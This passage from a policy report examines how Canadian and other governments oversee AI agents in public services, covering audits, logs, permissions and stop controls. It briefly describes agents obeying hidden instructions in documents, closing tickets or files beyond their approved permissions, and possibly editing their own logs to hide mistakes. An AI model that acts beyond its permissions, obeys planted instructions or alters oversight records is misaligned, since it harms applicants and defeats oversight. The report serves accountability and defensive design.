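A department might hope to meet its duty to explain by giving the applicant a log of the agent's actions. In the case of the two Tremblays, the log could show that the agent opened a record with an unpaid debt, and Jeanne Tremblay would see at once that the debt was not hers. For this kind of error, a log may be better than a polished explanation because it shows which record the agent used.

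But the log would not show why the agent matched her to that record, or whether it would have recommended refusal anyway. TBS says an explanation might describe, for example, a decision tree, a score or the weights of certain factors. These suit a conventional scoring model, but the reason a language model generates for a recommendation may have little to do with how it reached the result.

The department could get better evidence by running the file again without the debt. An agent may give different answers to the same file, so one run would not be enough. If the agent recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the debt and in 2 of 20 without it, the department could tell Tremblay with some confidence that the debt was the main factor. The department would need the same version of the model and a copy of the file as it stood at the time, and it would have to run the tests where the agent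 could not send anything. That is too much work for every refusal but reasonable when someone challenges one.

Digital Watch's *Canada's IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* reports that IRCC does not use autonomous agents that can refuse applications. The department considers systems that learn and adapt independently generally unsuitable for administrative decisions, because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce.

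An applicant might not be able to obtain the log for a court case, because a department could cite *Mehrara* and call it working notes. The comparison is weak, since a log records what the software did to her file, while an officer's notes record what a person was thinking. If the agent closed the file without an officer, the log might be the only evidence of why. The judge's warning about deleted material would then matter more, and a department would be wise to keep the log at least until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

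### Appealing a decision or undoing an action

An appeal suits a dispute about whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but many of the ways an agent can go wrong involve no such dispute.

| What went wrong | What an appeal offers | What undoing the action offers |
|---|---|---|
| An officer refuses a benefit on a bad recommendation | A new look at the evidence | Little, because someone still has to decide |
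| The agent sends a refusal after the officer approved | A slow route to a result the officer already reached | A corrected letter and an open file, possibly the same day |
| The agent closes a file over a request that the applicant never saw | A review, if the closure counts as a decision | An open file and a new deadline |
| The agent leaves a file frozen in the fraud queue | Nothing until someone decides | A moving file, but not the lost weeks |
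| The agent emails a record to a stranger | Nothing | Little, because the stranger may keep a copy |

The gap is clearest in the case of the frozen file, where the applicant has no refusal to appeal and no right to an individual explanation. She could ask the Federal Court to order the department to decide, but the court would expect her to show that the delay had become unreasonable, and by then she might have missed several months' rent. An employee who could see the file and move it forward would help her far more.

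If her information leaks, she has neither remedy. She can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, whose investigation may establish what happened. But she first needs the department to tell her which information leaked, so that she can watch for fraud.

Reversing an action may not undo all its effects, even when the reversal is technically easy. Other systems may have already acted on the error, as when ArriveCAN passed its wrong values to the health agency. Reopening a file does not pay the benefits missed while it was closed, so the department may also have to backdate payments. And if employees quietly reverse mistakes, the applicant may never find out why her payment was late, and the department may not look for other people with the same problem.

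The proposed duty to keep records would help here if its wording is read broadly. It covers human overrides of a system's "decision or assessment", but an employee who reopens a wrongly closed file has overridden an action, which may be neither. The department could instead record the closure as an unexpected impact, if someone noticed it. Counting every reversal would be simpler and would show which of the agent's actions go wrong most often.

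Reversing an agent's mistake can also hurt people. If an agent wrongly approves a benefit and the department reverses the approval six months later, the recipient may owe thousands of dollars that she has already spent. The reversal is a new decision against her, so she should get notice, an explanation and a chance to appeal before it takes effect. A department should therefore be able to undo an agent's mistakes quickly when the correction helps the client, but it should move more slowly otherwise.

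TBS could adapt its standard on recourse fairly easily. Recourse now has to be timely, effective and easy to access when someone challenges an administrative decision. If the standard covered any action that affects a client's file, departments would need to give people a way to reach an employee with the authority to reverse the action. Formal appeals would remain for disagreements about the decision itself.

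### The July 2026 consultation

The federal government has started to consider what people should know about agents, mostly outside the directive. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) invited comments from 23 July to 23 September on five subjects, including tracking the activity and interactions of AI agents.

The discussion paper, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* (2026), identifies the right problem. It warns that users may not know what permissions an agent has, whether a human remains in control, or how to challenge or reverse what it has done. It lists several things that organisations might disclose:

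- when and how they use agents;
- what types of action those agents can take;
- how humans oversee them;
- which agent did what when several work together.

The paper presents these as possibilities rather than proposed rules. It leaves open whether government action would add anything to the standards industry is developing, and it describes work on activity logs and verifiable identities for agents as immature.

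Its main example is a shopper whose agent orders twelve packages of a household item instead of one package of twelve. The shopper chose the agent, gave it a credit card and can stop using it. A benefit applicant can do none of these things, because the agent works for the department. Disclosure to "users" could therefore leave the applicant out unless the government also requires disclosure to people the agent affects. The list of actions would be the most useful item for the applicant, since a notice about a run-time agent would have to include it.

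The paper also describes the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, which requires defendants to disclose relevant evidence when a claimant asks for it. This gives companies a reason to document what their agents do. A similar duty on Canadian departments could ease the problem in *Mehrara*, because applicants would not have to prove how a tool affected them before they could see the records.

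New legislation may not help for some time. Geist (2026) argues in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* that Bill C-36, the government's privacy reform bill, is unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. The government is still reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs departments, separately. For the next few years, people who deal with a department's agent will probably have to rely on the directive, and on whatever the department chooses to tell them about actions the directive does not cover.

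## What auditors have found

Most of the evidence on how the directive works comes from departments' own accounts of their systems, which an auditor can check. For example, if a department states in its AIA that it logs every decision, the auditor can ask for the log from a particular day and check whether the entries for a few decisions are right.

Audit results can differ a lot from a self-assessment. Since 2019, the Canada Revenue Agency has reported accuracy and call quality rates above 87 per cent at its contact centres, based on its own evaluators' reviews of recorded calls. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls and asked general tax questions. Employees answered the questions about individual taxes accurately only 17 per cent of the time.

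That comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because general questions make up only about a fifth of the calls its employees answer. The auditors found that 93 per cent of the answers in recorded calls about people's own tax accounts were accurate. But they also checked a sample of the agency's evaluations, and judged only half of the business tax calls in it complete. The agency had rated all of those calls accurate and complete.

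### The federal audit that touched on the directive

The federal Auditor General seems to have come closest to auditing the directive in a few paragraphs of a 2023 report on immigration backlogs, *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*. The report covered eight immigration programs. In one, for spouses and partners already living in Canada, IRCC had used an automated tool since April 2021. The tool passes applications that meet set eligibility criteria and sends the rest to an officer. An officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision for every application.

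IRCC had done what the directive required before launch. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the department had assessed the tool, arranged a peer review, analysed the effects on different groups, and planned how to check that the tool reached the same result as an officer. In December 2023, an audit official told MPs that IRCC "did comply with the requirements" (openparliament.ca, 2023).

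IRCC intended officers to spend the time the tool saved on applications that needed manual assessment, so that both groups of applicants would wait about equally long. After launch, it did not monitor whether this happened. Applications that the tool passed took an average of 7.7 months, compared with 9.5 months for the others. IRCC knew it was finalising the automated group faster to meet higher admission targets, but had no plan to reduce the difference.

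The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual assessment, and those applicants waited twice as long for a decision. Indian and South Korean applicants were more likely to get an automatic pass and a fast result. The auditors accepted that some of the manual cases may have been more complex, so the tool did not necessarily cause the whole gap. IRCC had not studied how much of the gap complexity explained.

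Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada responded that the tool never refuses applications or recommends refusal. By the end of October 2023, the department had finalised more than 63,500 applications that the tool had sorted, and it promised a report on processing times by January 2024. The promise was more useful than the point about refusals, because the auditors had complained about delays. A tool can match officers' decisions on every file and still leave some applicants waiting longer. The directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, but the auditors did not call this failure a breach, perhaps because the tool's eligibility results were not the problem.

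The audit covers one tool, in the department that has published the most AIAs, so its result does not show that the directive works across government. The auditors also reviewed 408 backlogged files to find out why applications stalled in all eight programs, but they did not use that sample to test the tool.

In the 2025 contact centre audit, the auditors also asked the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it got two right. Publicly available AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few to establish how accurate any of these tools is, and the agency is exempt from the directive anyway. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a reply to MPs, said that a generative AI chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 webpages instead of 6,000. That should let it answer more questions, though not necessarily more accurately.

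### What nobody has tested

A fuller federal audit may be coming. In spring 2026, Auditor General Karen Hogan told MPs that her office was "planning to review the use of artificial intelligence by departments", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #31 for Public Accounts* (2026). She said her staff would have to develop the skills for it.

It does not appear to be among the nine reports that the auditor general's office tabled on 29 October, which The Canadian Press covered in *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026). *Auditor general to release reports on greenhouse gases, coal exports, pesticides* (Bronskill, 2026) lists subjects including dental care, ammunition and customs duties. The closest to AI is an audit of how agencies bought call centre systems.

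Departments also have internal auditors. Public Safety Canada's *Key Compliance Attributes of Internal Audit* explains that Treasury Board policy calls for internal audit to be independent of departmental management. An internal auditor could therefore check an AIA without depending on the official who approved it. But published internal audits that test compliance with the directive are hard to find, if any exist.

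The Canada Revenue Agency's *Oversight, Use, and Continuous Improvement of Business Intelligence* (2024) found cases where nobody had reviewed potentially outdated business intelligence for several years. The finding isn't directly about automated decisions, but it's a reason to check whether departments carry out the AIA reviews they schedule.

The gap would be fairly easy to confirm, because departments have to publish the audits they plan for the coming year, under rules quoted in the Government of Canada's *2025–2026 List of Planned Internal Audit Engagements*. Someone could count how many of the lists from the roughly 97 institutions under the directive mention the directive.

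In August 2026, the Institute of Internal Auditors asked the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, for a government-wide directive on the internal audit of AI, in *Advancing Standardized Artificial Intelligence Safeguards to Protect Canadians* (2026). The institute has an interest in the request because it represents the people who would do this work. The government could start auditing AI without a new directive, though. The Comptroller General of Canada (2025) had already audited professional services contracts across government, after the President of the Treasury Board announced the audit in March 2024.

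A similar audit of the directive could examine ten systems with published AIAs and ten that departments had judged out of scope. For the first ten, the auditors would check whether the answers were true and whether the promised safeguards existed. They would probably learn more from the second ten, because no published audit has established how often departments get the scope test wrong.

### Ontario's directive and its missing last step

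The most detailed Canadian audit of government AI is the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026). It examined the province's own AI Directive, which applies to provincial ministries and agencies but not to federal departments.

Ontario's directive applies when a ministry uses an AI system, while the federal directive applies when a system helps make a decision. Ontario's directive therefore covers a ministry's chatbot even if no one has identified a decision it helps make. But the federal directive covers systems built on simple hand-written rules, which might not count as AI in Ontario.

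An Ontario ministry that wants to use AI completes a workbook explaining how the project meets the directive. A steering committee of executives reviews the risks and endorses the project, then a council of technology leaders approves it. The final step is to track projects after endorsement, but the ministry in charge of AI had not decided who would do this, how, or when. The executives could therefore endorse a project based on its workbook and never learn whether it worked as described.

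The auditors worked from January to November 2025. They interviewed officials and members of the steering committee, and tested selected AI projects from the previous five fiscal years against the directive. They did not publish how many projects they selected or how many complied. The audit therefore can't provide a compliance rate for the province, but its findings about particular systems are much stronger.

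### The face check tested on 214 people

Ontario's Document Verification Service will let people prove their identity online before using government services. Users take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face. Facial recognition software then checks that they are a real person and match their identity document. The province expects to use the service for social assistance and health programs eventually, so a false rejection could delay someone's benefits.

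Ontario's directive requires ministries to test AI systems with representative data. The ministry relied on two reports from the vendor. The first, from 2022, covered 214 people, a group it described as "too small". The group was also not diverse enough to represent Canada's population. The second, from 2023, tested whether the software could detect fake faces, but covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

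A test of 214 people can easily miss a serious problem in a small group. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the sample has about 11 people in it. Even if the software wrongly rejected one in ten people from that group, there would be about a 31 per cent chance that all 11 passed. The ministry could then conclude that the software worked well for that group.

The auditors found that the ministry could not know whether the software discriminates, because it had not challenged the vendor's reports and had no plans to do better tests or monitor for bias after launch. The audit itself did not show discrimination. The ministry agreed with the recommendation to validate vendors' tests. It has since reported a phased launch with more diverse testers, and other ways to get services, such as going in person. The auditors have not verified these changes and will review them in a follow-up after two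 years.

### Staff using unapproved AI websites

Ontario had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which has a feature that keeps their data in the government's secure environment. Between late April and mid-August 2025, it accounted for about 6 per cent of their use of generative AI websites, and other popular sites accounted for the rest.

From April to August, 12,000 employees visited about 400 AI-related websites. Microsoft's security software gave 244 of the sites a score of five or less out of ten, which the auditors treated as unsafe or unsecured. Ontario had not blocked many of these sites. It was also slow to block one site that the federal and British Columbia governments blocked in February 2025. Ontario warned its staff that month but did not block the site until March.

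The scores rate the websites, not how employees used them. An employee could have asked an unsafe site for a recipe or pasted in a citizen's health card number. The ministry could see which employees visited which sites and how much data they sent, but it had no controls to monitor what they did there, such as uploading personal information. The auditors therefore reported a risk of leaks but could not say whether any had happened.

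Even the approved tool was safe only if employees used it correctly. Its data protection switched on automatically in Microsoft's browser, but employees could bypass it by opening the same website in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government account. The province had a good training course on these dangers, but it was optional, and only 1,800 of the 55,000 employees had completed it.

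The ministry agreed with all the recommendations on this subject. It reported that it had blocked high-risk sites since the audit and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. That figure doesn't show whether those users have stopped using the other sites.

### AI note-takers that recorded the wrong drug

The audit's most worrying results concern AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors to sell these systems to doctors and other health professionals. In its evaluation, it gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals examine the notes. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors.

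| Error in the notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |

Some notes reported that the doctor had found no masses, although nobody in the recording had discussed this. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often the systems would make such mistakes in clinics. Doctors are supposed to review the notes, but the systems did not require them to confirm that they had.

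The evaluators had noticed these errors in testing, but the scoring gave accuracy too little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, while having a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum in any category at this stage, so a vendor with no points for accuracy, bias controls or system security could still have passed with 407. The federal AIA's scoring has a similar weakness.

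Supply Ontario also accepted many of the vendors' claims without checking them. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five submitted no privacy and threat assessments. All had declared that they kept the necessary documents. The vendors produced their test notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, which would make the error counts in the table too low.

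Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the existing balance was appropriate given the mandatory requirements. It did agree to set minimum scores, which should matter more because a vendor with a low score for accuracy would then fail even if it had a strong presence in Ontario. The agency also agreed to require evidence of bias testing, but committed only to "consider" live demonstrations and to study whether it could make doctors confirm their review.

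### Australia, and the failures that recur

Australia's auditors found some of the same problems at the national tax office. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) examined whether the tax office had effective arrangements for adopting AI. It found them "partly effective", according to IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals*, although the tax office already had 43 AI models in production. The auditors made seven recommendations, including on risk management and evaluation, and the tax office agreed to them all.

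*AI policies still missing at 20 federal agencies* reports audit figures for the wider Australian government. The number of agencies using AI rose from 27 to 56 in the year to July 2024. More than 40 had no assurance arrangements, meaning no established way to check that their AI and its safeguards worked. Almost two dozen had no internal policy on AI. Most of the agencies using AI would have had trouble proving that their systems worked properly, though the figures don't show that the systems were faulty.

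The clearest recurring failure is weak checking after approval. IRCC did not monitor waiting times, Ontario had not organised its tracking step, and most Australian agencies using AI had no assurance arrangements. This is probably because a launch has a deadline and an official waiting to approve it, while nobody is waiting for monitoring results a year later.

Ontario organisations accepted claims without evidence for both the face check and the AI scribes. The Canadian tax agency made a related mistake when it trusted evaluators who missed incomplete answers. In each case, the organisation did not adequately test a document stating that things were fine.

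Other failures look more local. One purchasing agency chose to give the generous points for an Ontario presence, and the federal government did not share Ontario's delay in blocking a website. The use of unapproved AI sites is harder to classify. Only the Ontario auditors published figures for it, but employees elsewhere have access to the same websites and the same reasons to use them.

### Comparing an agent's permissions with its actions

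None of these audits tested an AI agent that could change records or close cases. But auditors can adapt the same methods to one, starting by checking what the agent is allowed to do.

For the benefits agent described earlier, an auditor would want three lists: the actions the department approved in its AIA or other documents, the permissions the agent's accounts have, and the actions the agent has taken. Differences between the lists would show the auditor which actions and permissions to investigate.

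| Approved? | Permission granted? | Used? | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Test a sample of the actions |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask whether the agent still needs the permission |
| No | Yes | No | Have the department remove it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Find out who approved it and whom it affected |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Look for a borrowed account or a second agent |

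Suppose the department approved the agent to request documents, route files and send letters. If its account can also change applicants' bank details, the auditor has found a problem even if the agent has never changed them. An auditor who tested only past decisions would miss it.

An auditor could use the same comparison to check IRCC's statement, reported by Digital Watch, that it has no autonomous agents that can refuse applications. The auditor could list every account that can record a refusal and confirm that a person controls each one. This should take days rather than months and wouldn't require understanding how a language model works.

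In the 2023 immigration audit, auditors examined nearly 6,000 applications and found 57 assigned to the codes of former employees. Those applications sat for 4 to 22 months until the auditors pointed them out. A department that retires an AI agent without closing its queue could leave applicants stuck in the same way.

An account that stays active can cause the opposite problem. The Ontario audit describes a hospital where, in September 2024, a former staff member's unapproved AI transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. An auditor who checked only the hospital's approved systems would not have found the tool, so the list of permissions has to come from the hospital's own accounts and meeting software.

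### Checking the logs in both directions

An auditor can take entries from the agent's log and check that each matches a real letter or a change to a file. This will find false entries but not actions the agent never logged. To find those, the auditor has to start with letters the department sent and files it closed, and look for the matching log entries.

An auditor should start with records from the mail server and the benefits system, because an agent's own summary of what it did may leave out the action that went wrong. From Ontario's web records, an auditor could see that an employee had visited a site and sent a large file, but not what the file contained. An agent's log needs to identify the record the agent opened, the change it made and the account it used, so that an auditor can tell what it did.

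The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose 1 per cent of the agent's actions are missing from its log. An auditor who traced 51 actions, the number of quality evaluations in the tax agency audit, would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none missing. With 300 actions, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If both systems used the same case numbers, software could compare every action and the auditor could investigate the mismatches.

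An agent could keep complete logs and still treat people badly. IRCC's tool could have had perfect records while Haitian applicants waited longer. The auditor should use the logs to compare, between groups of applicants, how long files spend in each queue, how often the agent asks for extra documents, and how many files it closes because the applicant didn't reply. If the results differ, the department should have to explain why, even if it doesn't consider any of those steps a decision.

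### Testing the agent and its stop control

Auditors can test some things only by running the agent. The federal auditors' phone calls are a good example to follow, because they tested the service that callers received. Auditors could send invented applications to a copy of the benefits agent with the same model and permissions, including a few that contain hidden instructions or involve two people with the same name. They should repeat each case several times and run the test themselves, because accepting results prepared by the supplier would repeat Supply Ontario's mistake with the AI scribes.

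The stop control needs a live test too. If a document states that an official can halt the agent at any time, the auditor should ask that official to do it, with little warning, while the copy is halfway through a batch of files. The auditor should measure the time between the order and the agent's last action. If the agent takes 1,200 actions over a seven-and-a-half-hour day, a 30-minute delay would let it take another 80.

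The auditor should then check what work continues after the agent stops. Fifty letters may still be waiting in a mail queue, or a second agent may be carrying on with work the first one gave it. Someone also has to find the half-finished files and decide what to do with them. Even if stopping the agent prevents one harm, it can cause another by freezing an applicant's file for three weeks. If the agent works at night, the test is worth repeating then, because the official who knows how to stop it may be asleep.

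Audits can be too slow to keep up with changes to an agent. Ontario's auditors finished their fieldwork in November 2025 and reported the following May. In that time, a department might have changed its agent's model and given it new tools. An outside auditor would do better to test whether the department runs these checks itself, then repeat a few to see whether it gets the same results. Internal auditors could do the same more often, as long as they don't run the checks for the managers they audit.

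Auditors also need access to the evidence. Hogan has repeatedly raised concerns about her office's right to information, and told MPs that the law should state it more clearly. If an agent runs on a supplier's computers, the department may not have the full logs or be able to copy the agent for testing. The audit rights that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required in its 2023 text covered only systems under the directive. If a department has judged its agent out of scope, an auditor may have to rely on whatever audit rights the department put in the contract.

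## Limits on what an agent may do, and how they could be made binding

An auditor can check whether an agent took only approved actions if the department recorded which actions it approved. TBS advises departments to keep this record in the Government of Canada's guide to agentic AI, which also covers logs, stop controls and human approval. Some of the guide's advice is stricter than the directive, but a department can launch an agent without following that advice.

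TBS bases the advice on two principles. Bounded autonomy limits what an agent can do, and recoverability makes its mistakes easier to stop and repair.

### Bounded autonomy

A department should limit the data an agent can see, the tools it can use and the actions it can take, and document those limits. TBS recommends "read-only by default", meaning the agent can view information and write drafts. The department adds the power to send, update or publish only where the work requires it, and only for that step. The benefits agent described earlier could then send a letter at step 8 but could not email anyone while reading an applicant's documents, when it would encounter any hidden instruction.

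These limits work best when they are technical. If a department tells its agent never to close a file but gives it an account that can, the applicant is relying on a language model to follow instructions. Removing that permission from the account makes the model's behaviour matter much less. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view in interim guidance in August 2026, warning against relying on safety features built into the model itself (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*).

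TBS also recommends rate limits, which cap how often an agent can act. Suppose the benefits agent normally refuses or closes 80 files over a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about 11 an hour. A limit of 20 an hour would rarely interfere with its work. But if a fault made it close every file it opened, it would have to stop after 20 instead of working through all 400. Twenty people would still be affected, so reaching the limit should also alert an employee.

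Each agent should have its own identity. If an agent closes a file through an officer's account, the records will show that the officer closed it, and nobody can easily tell which of them did. The department also couldn't turn off the agent's access without locking out the officer.

A named role should be accountable for each agent and any sub-agents it uses, with a delegate to cover absences. TBS advises departments to pause the agent, deactivate it or transfer it to someone else when the person in that role leaves. A similar rule could have helped IRCC, where applications sat for months assigned to the codes of former employees.

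In practice, it could still be unclear who is responsible for an agent. The directive makes an assistant deputy minister or another senior official responsible for the system, while the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends that a department's chief data officer take a leading role in governing AI. A third person may manage the agent day to day. An employee who notices the agent sending wrong letters needs to know which of them has the authority to stop it.

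### Recoverability

TBS wants employees to be able to pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe state. The stop control has to be outside the agent, so that it still works if the agent malfunctions. TBS advises departments to design for the possibility that someone will eventually compromise an agent, its tools or its credentials.

The logs should be outside the agent's control too, because an agent that could edit them might remove evidence of its own mistakes. A department can have the benefits system and the mail server record what the agent does, instead of asking the agent to report it.

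TBS is less clear about what the logs should contain. In one part of the guide, it calls for a full log of all actions, and in another it refers to "key" actions. For each use of a tool, it suggests recording the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent passed to it. The department would record the information itself only when oversight, security or the integrity of the program requires it. This protects privacy, but if the agent opened the wrong client's record, a log showing only that it had looked up "a client number" would not reveal the mistake. For an agent that handles benefits, the department should record the client number as necessary for oversight and restrict who can read the log.

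Where possible, a department should make the agent's actions reversible, for example by keeping earlier versions of records. Where it can't, TBS suggests previews, human approval and ways to correct the result afterwards. It also recommends a legal review to find uses that would be inappropriate because the agent's actions can't be fully undone or the law doesn't allow them to be. That review could matter a lot for the benefits agent, because the software might be able to reopen a refused application in seconds, but the department may have no legal power to change a final decision without an appeal.

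### When a person has to confirm an action

TBS advises departments to include a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes the state of a system, such as by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record. It allows an exception only if the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". The table applies this rule to the benefits agent, but the answers are not TBS's.

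| Action | Demonstrably low impact? | Trivially reversible? | Needs confirmation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves a file between two equally fast queues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves a file to the fraud queue | No, because the applicant may wait for weeks | Yes, if someone notices soon | Yes |
| Asks for a missing document | Yes, if an officer checks the file before it closes | No, because the applicant may already have read the message | Yes, on a strict reading |
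| Refuses the benefit and closes the file | No | No | Yes |

The word "demonstrably" means that a department needs evidence. A new agent has no record of safe performance, so an officer would have to confirm most of its actions at first, and the department could relax that requirement as results came in. TBS seems to expect this gradual approach, since it describes permissions growing as a department gains confidence and experience.

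An officer who has to confirm every document request has less time for refusals, where a mistake does more harm. But exempting all these requests as "trivially reversible" because the department can always send a correction would stretch the term. It would be better to exempt only messages that cannot harm the applicant before an officer has looked at the file.

The directive lets a system at Level I or II refuse a benefit without an officer. TBS's guide calls for a person to confirm refusals at any level, but the guide is only advice. A department could therefore let its agent issue refusals alone at Levels I and II and still comply with the directive.

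### The agent that closed tickets

TBS illustrates the controls with an invented case in which a service agent meant to draft replies began closing tickets during a surge in requests. In the version where the department prepares properly, the agent runs in "draft only" mode, with a short list of allowed actions and no ability to send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it triggers a closure anyway, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Employees also have a one-click stop button, and they tested a way to reopen tickets before launch.

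When the surge comes, the agent still triggers closures. TBS presents this as a success because the team notices immediately, reopens the tickets and completes the service. The recovery works, but the limit on the agent's permissions fails, because permitted actions can still set off the ticketing system's automatic closures.

A department therefore needs to know which actions the agent can take and what each one triggers in other systems. It could identify these effects by having the agent perform every permitted action on a test ticket and checking what else changed. An afternoon of such testing would probably have revealed the automatic closure before launch.

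In the second case study, an agent reads documents that contain hidden instructions. The department blocks external sharing by default, removes links and scripts from documents, and lets the agent do only a few things, such as adding a tag or sending a document for review. It also tries to trick the agent before launch. These limits would have made the field checker much safer, because it could not have emailed files to an outside address even if it had obeyed a hidden instruction.

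### Which controls are binding

The first column of the table lists controls that are only advice, and the second lists duties that are mandatory for systems the directive covers. These duties come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text, except where the table marks a proposal from November 2024.

| Control in TBS's guide (advice) | Nearest duty in the directive (mandatory) | What the duty leaves out |
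|---|---|---|
| Limits on data, tools and actions | Assess security risks and control access to data | Which tools the system can use |
| Read-only by default, rate limits and an identity for each agent | None | All three |
| A named owner and a delegate | A senior official is responsible for the system | What happens to the agent when its owner leaves |
| A person confirms state-changing actions | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Actions after the decision, and most actions at Levels I and II |
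| Logs that the agent cannot alter | Document decisions, and assessments (2024 proposal) | Other actions, and protecting the log from the system |
| A pause control outside the agent | Plan for the system being unavailable | Stopping a system that is running but doing harm |
| Reversible actions | Provide recourse; record overrides (2024 proposal) | Undoing something that nobody considers a decision |
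| Reassessment when tools or permissions change | Update the AIA when functionality or scope changes | New permissions that leave the function the same |

The directive is weakest on stopping a system. Its duty to plan for an outage is meant to keep the service going when the software fails, which is almost the opposite problem. Even that duty seems to be missing from the requirements the Government of Canada proposed in November 2024, perhaps because its security policy already covers continuity.

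Other rules make some of the advice binding indirectly. Departments have to protect personal information and keep proper records whether or not they use an agent, so giving an agent access to every client's file could breach the privacy rules. But a department could follow those rules and still have no tested way to stop its agent.

### Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia

Other governments have reached similar conclusions about controls, and most of them also rely on guidance.

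| Government and document | Status | When a person should be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, guide on agentic AI | Advice | Before any state-changing action, unless its impact is low and it is easy to reverse |
| Singapore, framework of January 2026 | Voluntary | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| United Kingdom, guidance of March 2026 | Guidance | In critical decisions, and to approve the agent before activation |
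| Australia, addendum of June 2026 | Best-practice guidance that uses the word "must" | When an action is irreversible or high-risk |

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote Singapore's framework for any organisation that deploys agents, including private companies. The country's digital ministry launched it in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework recommends regular audits of human oversight, because automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents become more capable. TBS's guide mentions reviewers' fatigue but doesn't specifically call for tests of whether they catch mistakes.

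Canada's confirmation rule looks stricter than Singapore's, mainly because it requires an officer to confirm an action unless the department can show that the action is minor and easy to reverse. Singapore's approach lets the agent go ahead unless someone has identified the action as high-stakes or irreversible. The difference matters for actions that are neither clearly minor nor clearly high-stakes, such as moving a file to the fraud queue. That move is reversible, and a busy manager may not think of it as high-stakes, so the Singaporean approach could let the agent make it alone.

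*AI Insights*, a guidance page from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers agents that employees set up for themselves. It calls for written approval from a manager or responsible officer before anyone activates such an agent, and for an inventory of what each one does. It also suggests that a department might forbid an agent from sending reports to a group email address, because the employee cannot always know who is in the group. This level of detail is useful because permission to "send email" could mean writing to one applicant or to 4,000 people, and a department should approve those separately.

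Australia has the most detailed rules of the three. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* extends the country's existing standard for government AI. Under its governance section, agencies "must" make a person accountable for an agent's decisions. Its design criteria require agencies to give each agent a unique identity, restrict its access, and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. Agencies must also monitor agents continuously. In one example, an agent is not allowed to delete emails or audit logs, and the agency using it should watch closely to make sure it doesn't.

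The addendum's choice between "must" and "should" is sometimes odd. Agencies "must" limit an agent to the tools it needs but only "should" list those tools, though it is hard to limit them without a list. The addendum also suggests prompting a model to think step by step and recording the result as an explanation. This record may help with debugging, but it would be a poor basis for telling an applicant why she lost a benefit.

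The addendum describes itself as best-practice guidance, so its "musts" are probably less binding than they sound. Australia also has a mandatory policy. Agencies must check every new AI use against the policy's scope criteria during design and document the result, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. They must also report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, as the APS Academy explains. The first of the new requirements took effect on 15 June 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) scheduled the rest for December.

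Canada could usefully copy Australia's documented scope check. If an Australian agency wrongly decides that its system is out of scope, an auditor can at least ask for the document.

New South Wales goes further by requiring an assessment whenever an agent is used, so nobody has to identify a decision first. Government programs that use agentic AI must go through the state's AI assessment framework, and a committee reviews high-risk projects, according to the NSW Government's *NSW leading the way on safe AI use*. The state is less strict about some individual controls. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) calls for a named owner and audit logs but only "ideally" a unique identity for each agent.

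### The case for leaving the wording alone

TBS has so far dealt with agents through guidance and left the directive's wording unchanged. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the Government of Canada's scope guide covers a system that makes "one or more decisions in a series" leading to the final one. On that reading, the benefits agent is already in scope, as are its document requests and file closures, and existing rules require the department to assess it, monitor it and provide recourse.

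Guidance is also easier to change. TBS plans to update its guide regularly as the technology develops, while amending the directive has been slow. A binding rule written for the agents of 2026 could be out of date before departments finish complying with it.

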